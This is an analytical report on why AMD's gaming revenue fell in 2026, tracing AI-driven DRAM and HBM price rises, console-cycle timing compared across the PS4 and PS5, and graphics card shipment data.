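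TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that the biggest cloud companies' capital expenditure would rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory and flash storage making up 47% of it in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Those figures imply that spending on everything else would fall about 9% in 2027. That is hard to believe when AMD expects its data center revenue to more than double that year, even though part of what its customers pay is for HBM. 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) reported that TrendForce has since lowered its forecasts for 2027 memory revenue, so the 68% is probably too high.

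Cloud companies have also reserved much of the supply in advance. Samsung is moving 60% to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements, according to Chen's *Samsung* (2026). TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) notes that several American cloud companies have agreements that limit how much suppliers can raise their prices. Other buyers have to compete for the remaining supply without those limits.

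In October, industry sources expected DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*). Total output is unlikely to fall that much while the factories are running, so the figure presumably refers to supply for buyers without long-term agreements, such as makers of PC memory modules.

CSIS, a Washington research institute, says in *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* that SK hynix's planned factories are unlikely to ease shortages before late 2027. Micron plans to start moving equipment into a new factory in Hiroshima in the second half of 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026). It must then install and test the equipment before it can ship memory in volume.

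### DRAM and HBM prices from 2025 to 2026

Large buyers pay contract prices, which they negotiate with memory makers, usually every quarter. The market changed quickly in late 2025, and TrendForce kept raising its forecast for the fourth quarter. In September it expected contract prices for conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM) to rise 8–13%, according to gmt8press' *Institution* (2025). A month later, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast to 18–23%. By late November it was 45–50%, as SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025) reported.

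Price increases were even larger the next quarter. TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) predicted that prices would almost double in three months. The increases then slowed, partly because PC and phone makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects prices to rise 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter of 2026.

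| Quarter | Rise in conventional DRAM contract prices from the quarter before |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 45–50% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 90–95% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about 40% (see below) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 13–18% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 10–15% |

All but one of these are TrendForce forecasts. The second-quarter figure of 2026 is a rough calculation from the rise over the whole year. The research firm Counterpoint found that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier while shipments were only about 4% higher, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price therefore rose to:

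4.69 ÷ 1.04 = 4.5 times its level a year before

Together, the other three increases in that period multiplied prices by about 3.3, which leaves a rise of roughly 40% for the second quarter. Conventional DRAM prices may have risen more, because Counterpoint's average includes HBM, which buyers usually order at prices fixed well in advance.

TrendForce's figures put DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at about 4.6 times its level a year earlier, close to Counterpoint's 4.7. Revenue rose 29.4% to $53.6 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, and Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports more than $192 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

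HBM is getting more expensive too. TrendForce expects HBM4, the generation in AMD's MI455X, to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). That is $24 to $44 per gigabyte, so the 432 gigabytes on one MI455X would cost AMD about $10,000 to $19,000. The HBM in a full Helios rack would cost $0.75 million to $1.4 million, or 14% to 27% of the rack's estimated price.

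The prices of HBM and ordinary DRAM affect each other because the two compete for wafers. If HBM takes three times the wafer area per gigabyte, a maker selling it at $24 to $44 a gigabyte gets the same revenue from a wafer as it would from DDR5 at $8 to $15. In late November 2026, American shoppers paid an average of about $675 for a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit, or $21 a gigabyte, according to *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026). Contract prices are lower than shop prices, but ordinary DRAM may well have become more profitable than HBM. TrendForce had predicted in October 2025 that DDR5 would be more profitable than HBM3E in 2026.

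The usual explanation, that makers neglect ordinary memory because HBM pays better, was probably true at the start of the shortage. By 2026, however, cloud companies were also bidding up ordinary server memory, and HBM buyers had to pay more to keep their share of the wafers.

### What this adds to the cost of a 16 GB graphics card

Market trackers publish much less about GDDR than about DDR5, so an estimate for graphics cards has to start from an assumption. AMD's own prices help to set a limit. In June 2025 it launched the Radeon RX 9060 XT at $299 with 8 gigabytes of memory and $349 with 16. The extra 8 gigabytes added $50, or about $6 a gigabyte, and that probably included some profit for the sellers. Suppose the memory itself cost $3 a gigabyte in the third quarter of 2025, and that GDDR then rose as much as DRAM in general:

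16 gigabytes × $3 = $48

$48 × 4.5 = $216

At a starting price of $3 a gigabyte, the memory for one card would cost $168 more than a year before. The increase would be $112 at a starting price of $2 and $224 at $4. In the second quarter of 2026, when AMD's gaming revenue fell 31%, DRAM cost about 3.9 times as much as in the third quarter of 2025, so the increase from a $3 starting price would be about $140. Many cards on sale that spring would have contained memory bought earlier for less.

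AMD, the board maker and the shop decide how much of the $168 to pass on to the buyer. The table shows three possibilities for the 16 GB RX 9060 XT and the faster RX 9070 XT, which also has 16 GB and launched at $599.

| | Card launched at $349 | Card launched at $599 |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers absorb half the increase | $433 (+24%) | $683 (+14%) |
| Sellers pass on the exact increase | $517 (+48%) | $767 (+28%) |
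| Sellers also keep a 15% margin on it | $547 (+57%) | $797 (+33%) |

Over time, buyers probably pay most of the increase. A board maker that earned 10% on a $349 card would make $35, so it couldn't absorb even half the increase without selling at a loss. Competition doesn't hold prices down much, because rival board makers face the same memory prices. AMD could charge less for its graphics chip, or board makers could produce more 8 GB cards, which would halve the extra cost.

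Higher memory prices affect cheaper cards most because the memory costs the same whether the graphics chip is fast or slow. AMD earns nothing from the higher card price if the extra money goes to the memory maker. A gamer who still has only $349 to spend must choose a card with less memory or a cheaper chip, or keep their old card.

### Other causes of high prices

Memory makers entered the shortage with little spare capacity, partly because of an earlier glut. According to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, the industry held 31 weeks of memory inventory in the first quarter of 2023. Memory makers responded by cutting production and delaying investment, so two years later they had fewer factories than they might have had otherwise.

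But conditions had returned to normal by 2024, well before the sharpest price rises. Shipments grew by about 4% in the year when prices rose four and a half times, which suggests that production cuts didn't cause those rises. The old cuts help explain why the makers couldn't respond quickly to the new demand. They may also explain some reluctance to build, since the makers remember the glut and earn far more during a shortage.

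Stockpiling pushed memory prices up further. In October 2025, sellers on the spot market, where buyers pay the current price for immediate delivery, held back stock because they expected prices to rise, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025). Some module makers stopped quoting prices. By the third quarter of 2026, buyers of phone memory held an average of 12 to 14 weeks of inventory, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026).

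If those buyers had previously kept eight weeks of stock, raising it to 13 would have added five weeks of purchases, or about 10% of a year's demand. That matters in a market where supply barely grows. But the effect is temporary, because once buyers feel safe, they can use up the extra stock and order less for a while.

Kota Nosaka, president of Micron Memory Japan, said in November 2026 that customers were receiving about half the DRAM they requested. The actual shortage is probably smaller, because buyers may be ordering more than they need, as with server processors.

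Tariffs can't account for the rise in DRAM prices, though they could have raised the price of a finished console or graphics card in the United States. A tariff raises prices in the country that imposes it, but memory contracts became more expensive worldwide. A 25% tariff would also have raised the cost of the memory in the example from $48 to only $60, well short of the estimated $216.

### Why AMD's PC processor sales rose anyway

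PCs need DRAM as much as graphics cards do, and PC makers faced the same shortage. Even so, revenue in AMD's Client business rose 23% in the second quarter while Gaming revenue fell 31%.

Part of the reason is that people kept buying PCs. TechRadar's *Our focus areas are enterprise* reported that Su expected the PC market to shrink slightly in 2026. But in August she said it had "actually held up better than most people would have thought", according to CRN's *AMD Q2 Earnings*.

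AMD shipped 34% more PC processors than a year earlier, which a steady market can't fully explain. AMD's share would have had to rise by about a third if industry shipments were flat, for example from 24% to 32%, or by about 40% if they fell 5%. Some of the chips may have gone into PC makers' inventories, but AMD almost certainly took many sales from Intel, which still sells most PC processors and had supply problems of its own.

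Business customers contributed to the growth, with sales of Ryzen PRO, AMD's line for business computers, rising by more than 50%. AMD doesn't publish the line's share of Client revenue, but if it was a quarter of the total a year earlier, growth of 50% would account for more than half of the 23% increase in Client revenue. Students and gamers are more likely than companies to wait when a laptop costs an extra $200, because companies often replace computers on a schedule and the increase is small next to the salary of the person using the laptop.

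AMD saw this difference in its own PC business. In May, Su said desktop sales had been a little weaker because more of those buyers are consumers, according to PC Gamer's *'We now expect second half gaming revenue to decline more than 20%'*.

Client revenue grew more slowly than shipments, so AMD's average price per PC processor must have fallen, even though it sold more Ryzen PRO chips. More expensive processors therefore don't seem to have driven the growth. On AMD's August call, Hu said the lower operating profit in Client and Gaming reflected spending on new products and "go-to-market activities" (marketing and sales support).

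Early buying is harder to measure. PC makers that expected component prices to rise had a reason to build machines sooner, and so would have needed processors sooner. AMD's third-quarter results are some evidence of early buying. Client revenue was about $2,949 million, according to Blackwood, 4% less than in the second quarter, although Hu had forecast slight growth. In November, Su said that sales to final buyers had slowed late in the quarter and that AMD was matching its shipments to those sales to keep inventories healthy, Kovar reported.

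Year-on-year growth fell from 23% to 7%, mostly because the comparison quarter in 2025 was stronger, so the slowdown was smaller than it looks. Third-quarter revenue was still 18% higher than in the second quarter of 2025. If early buying had produced most of the growth, revenue should have fallen by much more than 4% in the third quarter, once PC makers had filled their warehouses. Early buying probably contributed a few percentage points.

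Higher memory prices may have hurt PC demand too, but AMD took enough business from Intel and sold enough to companies replacing their computers to outweigh weaker consumer demand. It had no similar opportunity in consoles because it already supplies the main chip for both the PlayStation and the Xbox.

In May, AMD forecast that gaming revenue would fall by more than 20% in the second half of the year. Hu attributed this to higher component and memory costs, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD expects 20% decline in gaming revenue* (2026). Her comment covered the whole Gaming business, including consoles, but it was about future demand, so it doesn't establish that memory caused the second-quarter fall.

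The PC market may not stay steady for long. Su told analysts in November that AMD was planning for industry shipments to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027. In a market 10% smaller, AMD would have to increase its share by about 11% to ship the same number of processors.

### When memory prices might fall

The memory makers expect the longest shortage. Samsung said in July 2026 that the shortage would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and would last through 2028. Micron also expects the market to tighten through 2028 and has already committed most of next year's supply (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*).

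These companies know their order books and construction schedules better than outsiders do. They also benefit when customers believe them, because a buyer who fears three years of shortages is more willing to sign a long contract at a high price.

Outside analysts mostly expect earlier relief. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell predicted in September that the gap between supply and demand would narrow significantly in 2027 (Chiang, 2026). Counterpoint expects prices to stabilize around the middle of 2027, though its research director MS Hwang had written in March that the turning point would probably be 2028, when a new group of factories increases production (Hwang, 2026). Some investors worry instead that the shortage could become a glut by 2028, and those worries halted a rally in memory companies' shares (Wang, 2026).

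TrendForce's forecast falls between those of the memory makers and the optimists. It expects DRAM to stay scarce throughout 2027 and become cheaper in 2028, and prices may be flat in the second half of 2027. It already sees an oversupply of flash memory, which stores files on phones and solid-state drives, and expects contract prices for it to start falling no later than the second quarter of 2027.

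These forecasts differ largely because of AI spending, which could change much faster than factories can be built. If cloud companies cut their orders, memory makers could move wafers back to PC and graphics memory within months. Long-term agreements would slow that shift, because the makers would still have to supply the memory those customers had reserved.

DRAM prices would remain very high after they stabilized. TrendForce forecasts that they will rise 5% to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3% to 8% in the second, and 0% to 5% in each of the last two. Those increases, together with the one expected for the end of 2026, would bring DRAM to roughly 5.4 to 6.8 times its price in the third quarter of 2025. The 16 gigabytes in the example card would cost about $260 to $325. Even if prices then halved in 2028, the memory would cost around three times as much as it did before the shortage.

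## Console chips late in a console generation

Sony shipped 36% fewer PlayStation 5 consoles in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which supports AMD's claim that its gaming revenue fell mainly because it sold fewer console chips. The reason Sony needed fewer chips is less clear. Su pointed to the stage of the console cycle, but the PlayStation 4 sold much better at the same age, and Sony had raised the price of the PS5 instead of cutting it. AMD's gaming revenue also fell from an unusually high level, because console makers had been restocking in mid-2025.

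### How AMD earns money from a console

A semi-custom chip begins with a development contract. Sony or Microsoft decides what the console should do and what the chip may cost, and AMD adapts its CPU and GPU designs to fit. Development takes several years, and the customer pays part of the cost. AMD then sells the chip to that one customer for as long as the console stays in production, often seven years or more. AMD earns a lower margin on these chips than on most of its other products, but it has a committed buyer before manufacturing starts.

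AMD records revenue from console chips well before anyone buys the consoles. Only Sony can use a PlayStation chip, and it has to pay for the ones it orders, so accounting rules generally have AMD record the revenue while it is still producing them. The chips then have to be built into consoles and shipped to shops, so AMD records much of its revenue from consoles sold at Christmas in the summer. Sony shipped 8.0 million PS5s in the fourth quarter of 2025, its biggest quarter of the year. In the same quarter, AMD's gaming revenue fell 35% from the third quarter, to $843 million, because of lower semi-custom sales, MarketBeat reported.

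Changes in a console maker's inventory can move AMD's console chip sales even when gamers keep buying at the same rate. Suppose shops sell 4 million consoles every quarter, and the console maker holds 2 million spare chips and unsold machines. If it decides 1 million is enough, it orders only 3 million chips that quarter, and AMD's sales to it drop 25%. In the next quarter it orders 4 million again, and those sales rise 33%.

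### The restocking of 2025

Something similar happened on a larger scale in 2024 and 2025. The table compares Sony's PS5 shipments with AMD's gaming revenue, which includes Radeon sales as well as console chips.

| Quarter | PS5 shipments (million) | AMD gaming revenue ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | 2.4 | 648 |
| July–September 2024 | 3.8 | 462 |
| October–December 2024 | 9.5 | about 560 |
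| January–March 2025 | 2.8 | 647 |
| April–June 2025 | 2.5 | 1,122 |
| July–September 2025 | 3.9 | about 1,300 |
| October–December 2025 | 8.0 | 843 |
| January–March 2026 | 1.5 | 720 |
| April–June 2026 | 1.6 | 779 |
| July–September 2026 | 2.6 | 773 |

AMD's gaming revenue halved between the first and third quarters of 2024. The Verge Today's *AMD’s AI earnings continue to rise* (2024) quoted AMD as attributing the drop to lower semi-custom revenue. Sony and Microsoft were working through excess stock, though PS5 sales hadn't collapsed.

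On its earnings call for the second quarter of 2025, AMD (2025) said that console inventories had returned to normal and that customers had started preparing for the holiday season. Semi-custom revenue rose by "a large double-digit percentage".

Between April and September 2025, Sony shipped 6.4 million PS5s, only 3% more than in the same months of 2024. AMD's gaming revenue more than doubled over the same period, from $1.1 billion to $2.4 billion. New Radeon cards contributed some of that increase. The Xbox probably contributed little, because Microsoft's hardware revenue was falling. Restocking of console chips is the most plausible explanation for much of the rest.

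Weaker PS5 sales could account for roughly 40% to 80% of the decline in AMD's semi-custom revenue in the second quarter of 2026. AMD attributed the $343 million (31%) fall in gaming revenue "primarily" to semi-custom chips, so revenue from those chips presumably fell by at least $172 million. It can't have fallen by more than $343 million, because graphics revenue was down as well. If Sony pays about $150 per chip, which is an assumption, 0.9 million fewer PS5s would reduce AMD's revenue by $135 million. Weaker Xbox sales and smaller additions to stock would have to account for the rest of the semi-custom decline.

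Semi-custom sales rose from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, which is consistent with a long-term decline because console makers normally order more chips as Christmas approaches. The rise was also small. AMD's total gaming revenue grew 8% between those quarters, compared with 73% between the same quarters of 2025.

### The PlayStation 5 beside the PlayStation 4

Sales of a console usually rise for three or four years and then decline. At first the manufacturer can't make enough, and there are few games. Production then catches up, more games come out, and the manufacturer cuts the price to reach people who wouldn't pay the original one. Eventually most people who want the console own one, and others wait for its successor.

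The PlayStation 4 came out in November 2013, and the PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series X and S came out in November 2020, so the two PlayStations are easy to compare at the same age. These are Sony's shipments, in millions, for financial years ending in March.

| Sony's financial year | PS4 | PS5 |
|---|---|---|
| First (November to March only) | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Second | 14.8 | 11.5 |
| Third | 17.7 | 19.1 |
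| Fourth | 20.0 | 20.8 |
| Fifth | 19.0 | 18.5 |
| Sixth | 17.8 | 15.9 |
| First half of the seventh | 6.0 | 4.2 |

PS4 and PS5 sales both peaked in the consoles' fourth year. Chip shortages slowed PS5 sales in the console's second year, but it then nearly caught up with the PS4. In June 2025 it was about 2 million units behind, according to DBLTAP's *PS5 keeps pace with PS4 as sales top 80 million* (2025). By March 2026 the gap had grown to 3.3 million, according to VGChartz's *PS5 Ships 93.7 Million Units as of March 2026* (2026). By September it was close to 5 million.

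The PS5 was therefore well past its peak in the second quarter of 2026, and some decline was normal. But the consoles date from 2020, and Sony sold about 14 million more PS4s after that console reached the age the PS5 was in September 2026, so GamesBeat (2026) went too far in writing that the fall in AMD's gaming revenue meant "2019-era machines near their end of life".

AMD's results from 2019, at the same point in the previous console generation, also fit Su's explanation. AMD reported console and server chips together that year, so there is no separate semi-custom figure. Revenue for the combined segment fell 12% year over year in the second quarter and 27% in the third, and AMD blamed semi-custom sales both times. Sales of EPYC server chips were growing, so console chip revenue must have fallen by more than those percentages. PS4 shipments in the second quarter were level with a year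 earlier, which suggests that console makers cut their chip orders before their own sales dropped.

AMD also expected the 2026 decline. In February, Su forecast that semi-custom revenue would fall by a "significant double digit percentage" in 2026 as the consoles entered their seventh year, according to GamesBeat's *AMD reports $10.3B in Q4 revenues, up 34% as AI drives sales* (2026). She made the forecast before Sony's largest price rise, but memory prices were already climbing fast. She would also have known her customers' orders for the coming months, so the forecast may have included some of the effect of memory costs.

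### How much the consoles' prices rose

The PS5 with a disc drive cost $500 in the United States at launch and still cost $500 in June 2025. Sony raised the price to $550 that August and to $650 in April 2026. Microsoft raised the price of the Xbox Series X from $500 to $600 in May 2025 and to $650 in October. Memory prices can't be the only cause, because the 2025 increases came before memory prices rose most steeply. US tariffs were probably a bigger factor then.

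Sony's accounts confirm that the price change was large. In the second quarter of 2026, hardware revenue fell only about 9.8% while unit sales fell 36%, according to Push Square's *PS5 Crawls Past 95 Million Units, Sales Down 36% Year-on-Year* (2026). Revenue per console therefore changed by:

0.902 ÷ 0.64 = 1.41

This is a 41% increase in yen, but the yen had weakened. Sony (2026) put the currency effect at 81.7 billion yen for the whole PlayStation business, or about 9% of its sales. Without that effect, revenue per console rose by roughly 30%, the same as the increase from $500 to $650. Push Square noted that the PS5 is the first Sony console to become more expensive with age.

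Sony also had a reason to make fewer consoles. Particle News' *Sony guides PlayStation sales lower as PS5 cools and memory costs rise* (2026) reported that Sony said in May 2026 it would base PS5 volumes on how much memory it could buy at a reasonable cost. Some of the missing shipments may therefore be consoles that people would have bought at the higher price but Sony chose not to build. AMD would lose the same chip sales whether the shortfall came from Sony's production limits or from weaker demand.

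### Separating age from price

The PS4 is a rough test because Sony didn't raise its US price late in its life. It was selling for $300, down from $400 at launch. The table compares the change in PS4 shipments, in millions, during the first nine months of 2019 with the change in PS5 shipments at the same age.

| | PS4, 2018 | PS4, 2019 | Change | PS5, 2025 | PS5, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
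| January–March | 2.5 | 2.6 | +4% | 2.8 | 1.5 | −46% |
| April–June | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0% | 2.5 | 1.6 | −36% |
| July–September | 3.9 | 2.8 | −28% | 3.9 | 2.6 | −33% |
| **Nine months** | **9.6** | **8.6** | **−10%** | **9.2** | **5.7** | **−38%** |

(Gematsu's *PS5 shipments top 97.9 million, Marvel’s Wolverine tops 2.4 million* (2026) gives the last quarter's decline as 0.9 million, but Sony's running totals make it 1.3 million.)

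If PS5 shipments had fallen 10%, as the PS4's did, Sony would have shipped about 8.3 million consoles in the first nine months of 2026. It shipped 5.7 million. By this measure, the console's age explains a little over a quarter of the fall. For April to September alone, when PS4 shipments fell 15%, age explains nearly half.

Higher prices could plausibly account for most of the rest of the second-quarter decline. If the consoles' age had reduced sales by 10%, the remaining drop would be about 29%, almost the same percentage as the price increase. A response of that size would not be surprising, because many gamers can put off buying a console.

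The timing fits less well, because the sharpest fall came between January and March, when the PS5 cost only 10% more than a year before. A $50 increase is unlikely to have cut sales by almost half. Sony reports the number of consoles it ships, not the number people buy, so shipments may have fallen because shops had consoles left over from Christmas. Sony may also have been saving memory for later in the year. In the summer, with the full price increase in effect, PS5 shipments fell only slightly faster than PS4 shipments had.

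The PS4 isn't a perfect comparison, either. Sony began describing the PlayStation 5 in April 2019, so some people probably stopped buying the PS4 and waited. People considering a PS5 in 2026 had no release date for a successor to wait for. The waiting would have made PS4 sales fall further than age alone, so the comparison may overstate how much age contributed to the PS5's decline.

On the other hand, the PS4's sales held up partly because it had become cheaper. Console makers usually cut the price of an old console to sell it to people who didn't want it at the original price, but Sony couldn't do that with the PS5 because memory had become too expensive. The PS5 has 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, as much as the card in the earlier cost example, so its memory also cost roughly $140 more by the second quarter of 2026. Sony would have lost a lot of money by cutting the price to $400.

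An older console needs a lower price to keep selling, but the PS5's price rose, so the decline can't be divided neatly into age and price. Su's explanation seems correct but incomplete. Age probably accounts for a quarter to half of the drop in PS5 shipments, and higher prices and limited memory for most of the rest.

Console sales fell mainly because Sony struggled to find new buyers, while people who already owned a PlayStation stayed interested. The PlayStation Network had 127 million monthly users in September 2026, 8 million more than a year earlier, Gematsu reported, and sales of PS4 and PS5 games rose by 7.9 million to 88.2 million in the quarter.

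The Xbox had been declining for longer. Microsoft reports percentage changes in hardware revenue instead of unit sales. That revenue fell 42% in the second quarter of 2024, almost a year before the first Xbox price rise in the United States. It fell 29% in the third quarter of 2025 and 32% in the fourth, even though each console cost more, so unit sales must have fallen further. Price increases probably deepened the decline, but they didn't start it. The console's age alone didn't start it either, because the PS5 is just as old and was selling far better in 2024. Microsoft had also begun releasing more of its own games on rival consoles, which gave people less reason to buy an Xbox.

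### Valve's Steam Deck and Steam Machine

Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam, is a smaller semi-custom customer. It has sold the handheld Steam Deck since 2022. Su said in February that Valve was on track to begin shipping its Steam Machine, a small PC for the living room, early in 2026.

Valve is unlikely to make up for the fall in PlayStation and Xbox orders. Even using the low estimate of $172 million for AMD's lost semi-custom revenue, Valve would have to buy more than a million extra chips in a quarter to replace it, at the assumed $150 per chip. Analysts estimated that the Steam Deck took about three years to sell 4 million units. The Steam Machine is also more exposed to the same rise in memory costs, because it has 24 gigabytes of memory in total, 50% more than the PS5.

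TechSpot counts the ROG Xbox Ally X and Lenovo's Legion Go 2 as semi-custom products too. Both handhelds use Ryzen Z2 chips, which AMD sells to several manufacturers, so the chips aren't semi-custom in the usual sense. Strong sales of these devices wouldn't necessarily increase AMD's semi-custom revenue.

### The next Xbox and PlayStation

AMD will supply the chip for the next Xbox. In 2025 it announced a multiyear agreement with Microsoft that covers consoles, PCs and handhelds. Su said in February 2026 that the chip was progressing well "to support a launch in 2027". She was describing AMD's readiness, not announcing a launch date for Microsoft.

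AMD is also working with Sony on Project Amethyst, a joint program to design graphics hardware that relies more on machine learning. Mark Cerny, the lead designer of the PS5, said in October 2025 that he hoped to use the results in a console within a few years. But Sony's chief executive, Hiroki Totoki, said in May 2026 that Sony had not decided when to launch the next PlayStation or what to charge, because it didn't know what components would cost, according to Particle News.

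Expensive memory could therefore keep AMD's console chip sales weak for longer. A new console normally needs more memory than the old one, so Sony may prefer to wait for lower prices. If it waits until 2028 or later, AMD will depend on the aging PS5 for another year or more. An Xbox launch in 2027 would help, but the PlayStation matters more to AMD because Sony sells many more consoles.

AMD should start earning revenue from the new consoles before they go on sale. The PS5 and Xbox Series consoles went on sale in November 2020, but revenue in AMD's combined console and server segment had already doubled between the second and third quarters of that year, from $565 million to $1.13 billion. If Microsoft launches in late 2027, AMD's semi-custom revenue would probably start to recover that summer.

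## Graphics cards: weak demand or limited supply

Desktop graphics card shipments reached 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026, the most in more than four years, so Su's remark that high prices had weighed on overall demand doesn't fit the market as a whole. AMD's own graphics revenue did fall, but the comparison was with a quarter in which AMD was launching new cards. Buyers also seem to have rushed to buy high-end cards, which AMD doesn't make. There is little evidence that AMD made fewer Radeon chips to make room for data center products, although AI demand did raise the price of the memory on every card.

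### Who sets the price of a card

AMD sells the graphics chip to board makers such as Asus, Sapphire and XFX, often in a bundle with the card's memory. The board maker, the distributor and the shop then each add their costs and margin. AMD recommends a price at launch, but shops don't have to follow it.

| Card | Memory | Launch | Recommended US price |
|---|---|---|---|
| RX 9070 XT | 16 gigabytes | March 2025 | $599 |
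| RX 9070 | 16 gigabytes | March 2025 | $549 |
| RX 9060 XT | 16 gigabytes | June 2025 | $349 |
| RX 9060 XT | 8 gigabytes | June 2025 | $299 |

For months after its launch, the RX 9070 XT often cost $700 or more in American shops, and it did not fall to about $599 until the autumn of 2025. Memory prices then rose sharply. Westphal (2026), in *AMD Radeon*, wrote that RX 9000 series prices had only risen since late November 2025 (the article misprints the year as 2026).

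Several reports of further price increases followed, all from the supply chain rather than AMD. In June, Khan (2026) reported in *AMD Reportedly Plots Another 10-15% RX 9000 Price Hike* that AMD was planning to raise prices because of DRAM costs, while Nvidia held its prices. On 1 July, Khan's *AMD Tells ASUS, XFX, And Sapphire To Brace For 10% Costlier Radeon* (2026) put the increase on the bundles at 10%, which is probably the same rise. In August, Killian (2026) repeated a rumor from China of an increase on AMD's cheaper cards in *AMD Finally Caves To Memory Shortage With GPU Price Hikes*. Another increase followed in October, according to Olšan's *Grafické karty Radeon co nevidět zdraží, AMD globálně zvedlo ceny*, and Funk (2026) warned of one more in November in *AMD Radeon GPU Prices May Spike Again Next Month*.

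If AMD charged a board maker $350 for the chip and memory of an RX 9070 XT, a 10% rise on that bundle would add only $35. By the earlier estimate, the memory alone cost about $140 more in the second quarter than before the shortage, so AMD or its partners must have raised prices several times or absorbed much of the cost. The July rise came too late to explain the second-quarter results. Westphal expected buyers to notice it from the autumn, after shops had sold the cards already made.

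The price of the RX 9070 XT may have risen fairly little from a year earlier. Adding $140 to its recommended price gives $739, only about 6% more than the $700 that many buyers were paying in the spring of 2025. The cheaper RX 9060 XT had not been selling at a similarly inflated price, so its buyers would have faced the full increase.

### Shipments and AMD's share

Jon Peddie Research estimates how many desktop cards the industry ships and whose chips are on them. AMD doesn't publish how many it ships. The last column below is the market total multiplied by AMD's share, except where Jon Peddie Research gave a number of cards.

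| Quarter | All cards (million) | AMD's share | AMD cards (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | 9.2 | 8% | 0.7 |
| Second, 2025 | 11.7 | about 6% | 0.7 |
| Third, 2025 | 12.0 | 7% | 0.8 |
| Fourth, 2025 | 11.9 | 8% | 1.0 |
| First, 2026 | 11.8 | 8% | 0.9 |
| Second, 2026 | 12.5 | about 8% | 1.0 |
| Third, 2026 | 11.2 | about 9% | 1.0 |

Jon Peddie Research (2025) valued the graphics card market at $8.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or about $730 a card.

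Figures for AMD's share call for a lot of caution. The firm first gave AMD 5% for the fourth quarter of 2025, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia dominates gaming GPU market with 95 percent share* (2026) called the lowest share ever for AMD or ATI, the graphics company AMD bought. PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) reported that the firm later added 400,000 cards and raised the share to 8%. PC Gamer also passed on a warning from the site 3D Center that the figures count chips going to card manufacturers, not cards that shops sell. The figures therefore can't distinguish manufacturers building up stock from gamers buying cards.

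The estimates also conflict with what AMD told investors. They show AMD shipping about 40% more cards in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before, yet Su said graphics revenue had fallen. Both can be true only if AMD's revenue per card fell by about 30% or more. A shift toward cheaper cards might explain some of that drop, but AMD was also selling more expensive memory in its bundles, which should have raised revenue per card. The firm probably undercounted AMD's cards in mid-2025, as it did later that year.

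The estimates show AMD's shipments rising slightly from the first quarter of 2026, while Hu said they fell. Hu's account is more reliable because AMD knows what it shipped. The estimates for the whole market should be more reliable than those for AMD, because an error of 400,000 cards is only about 3% of a quarter's total shipments.

### Whether prices weighed on demand

The second quarter is usually weaker than the first, but in 2026 graphics card shipments rose by about 6% from the first quarter and were about 7% higher than a year earlier. The 10% increase in the headline of Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (2026) doesn't match the firm's own unit counts. PC makers didn't drive the rise, since shipments of desktop processors fell by a third over the year to 14 million. Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5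 million* concluded that most of the cards went to gamers buying in shops. Shipments of all standalone GPUs, including laptop chips, rose 14.1% over the year, according to TechSpot's *GPU shipments surged 12% despite weaker PC demand and higher memory costs* (2026).

Peddie's theory was that people bought cards before prices rose further. Shipments then fell 9.9% in the third quarter, which is consistent with this theory. *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (Peddie, 2026) puts the ten-year average for that quarter at a 13.6% increase, which would have meant about 14.2 million cards instead of 11.2 million.

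Combining the two quarters removes most of the effect of customers buying in the second quarter instead of the third. The industry shipped 23.7 million cards from April to September 2026, the same as in those months of 2025. Higher prices therefore didn't cause a fall in shipments, though they may well have prevented growth.

Su's explanation therefore looks too early for the market as a whole and would have fitted the third quarter better. Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, said that prices had by then gone "beyond what many buyers would pay". The firm now expects annual shipments to fall by a quarter between 2025 and 2028, to 33.6 million, though its forecasts have a mixed record. Early in 2026 it expected the market to shrink by almost 10% that year, which would now require the industry to ship fewer than 5 million cards in the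 fourth quarter.

### Why Radeon fell while the market grew

Radeon revenue rose year over year in the first quarter of 2026 and fell in the second, which may have been because board makers stockpiled. Memory contract prices almost doubled at the start of the year, so board makers had a good reason to order early and then buy less once their warehouses were full. 3D Center raised the possibility of stockpiling when the first-quarter figures came out.

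The comparison with 2025 was also much harder in the second quarter. AMD launched the RX 9070 cards in March 2025 and the RX 9060 XT in June, so it was supplying board makers with chips for the first large batches that quarter, while a year later it had no new generation to sell.

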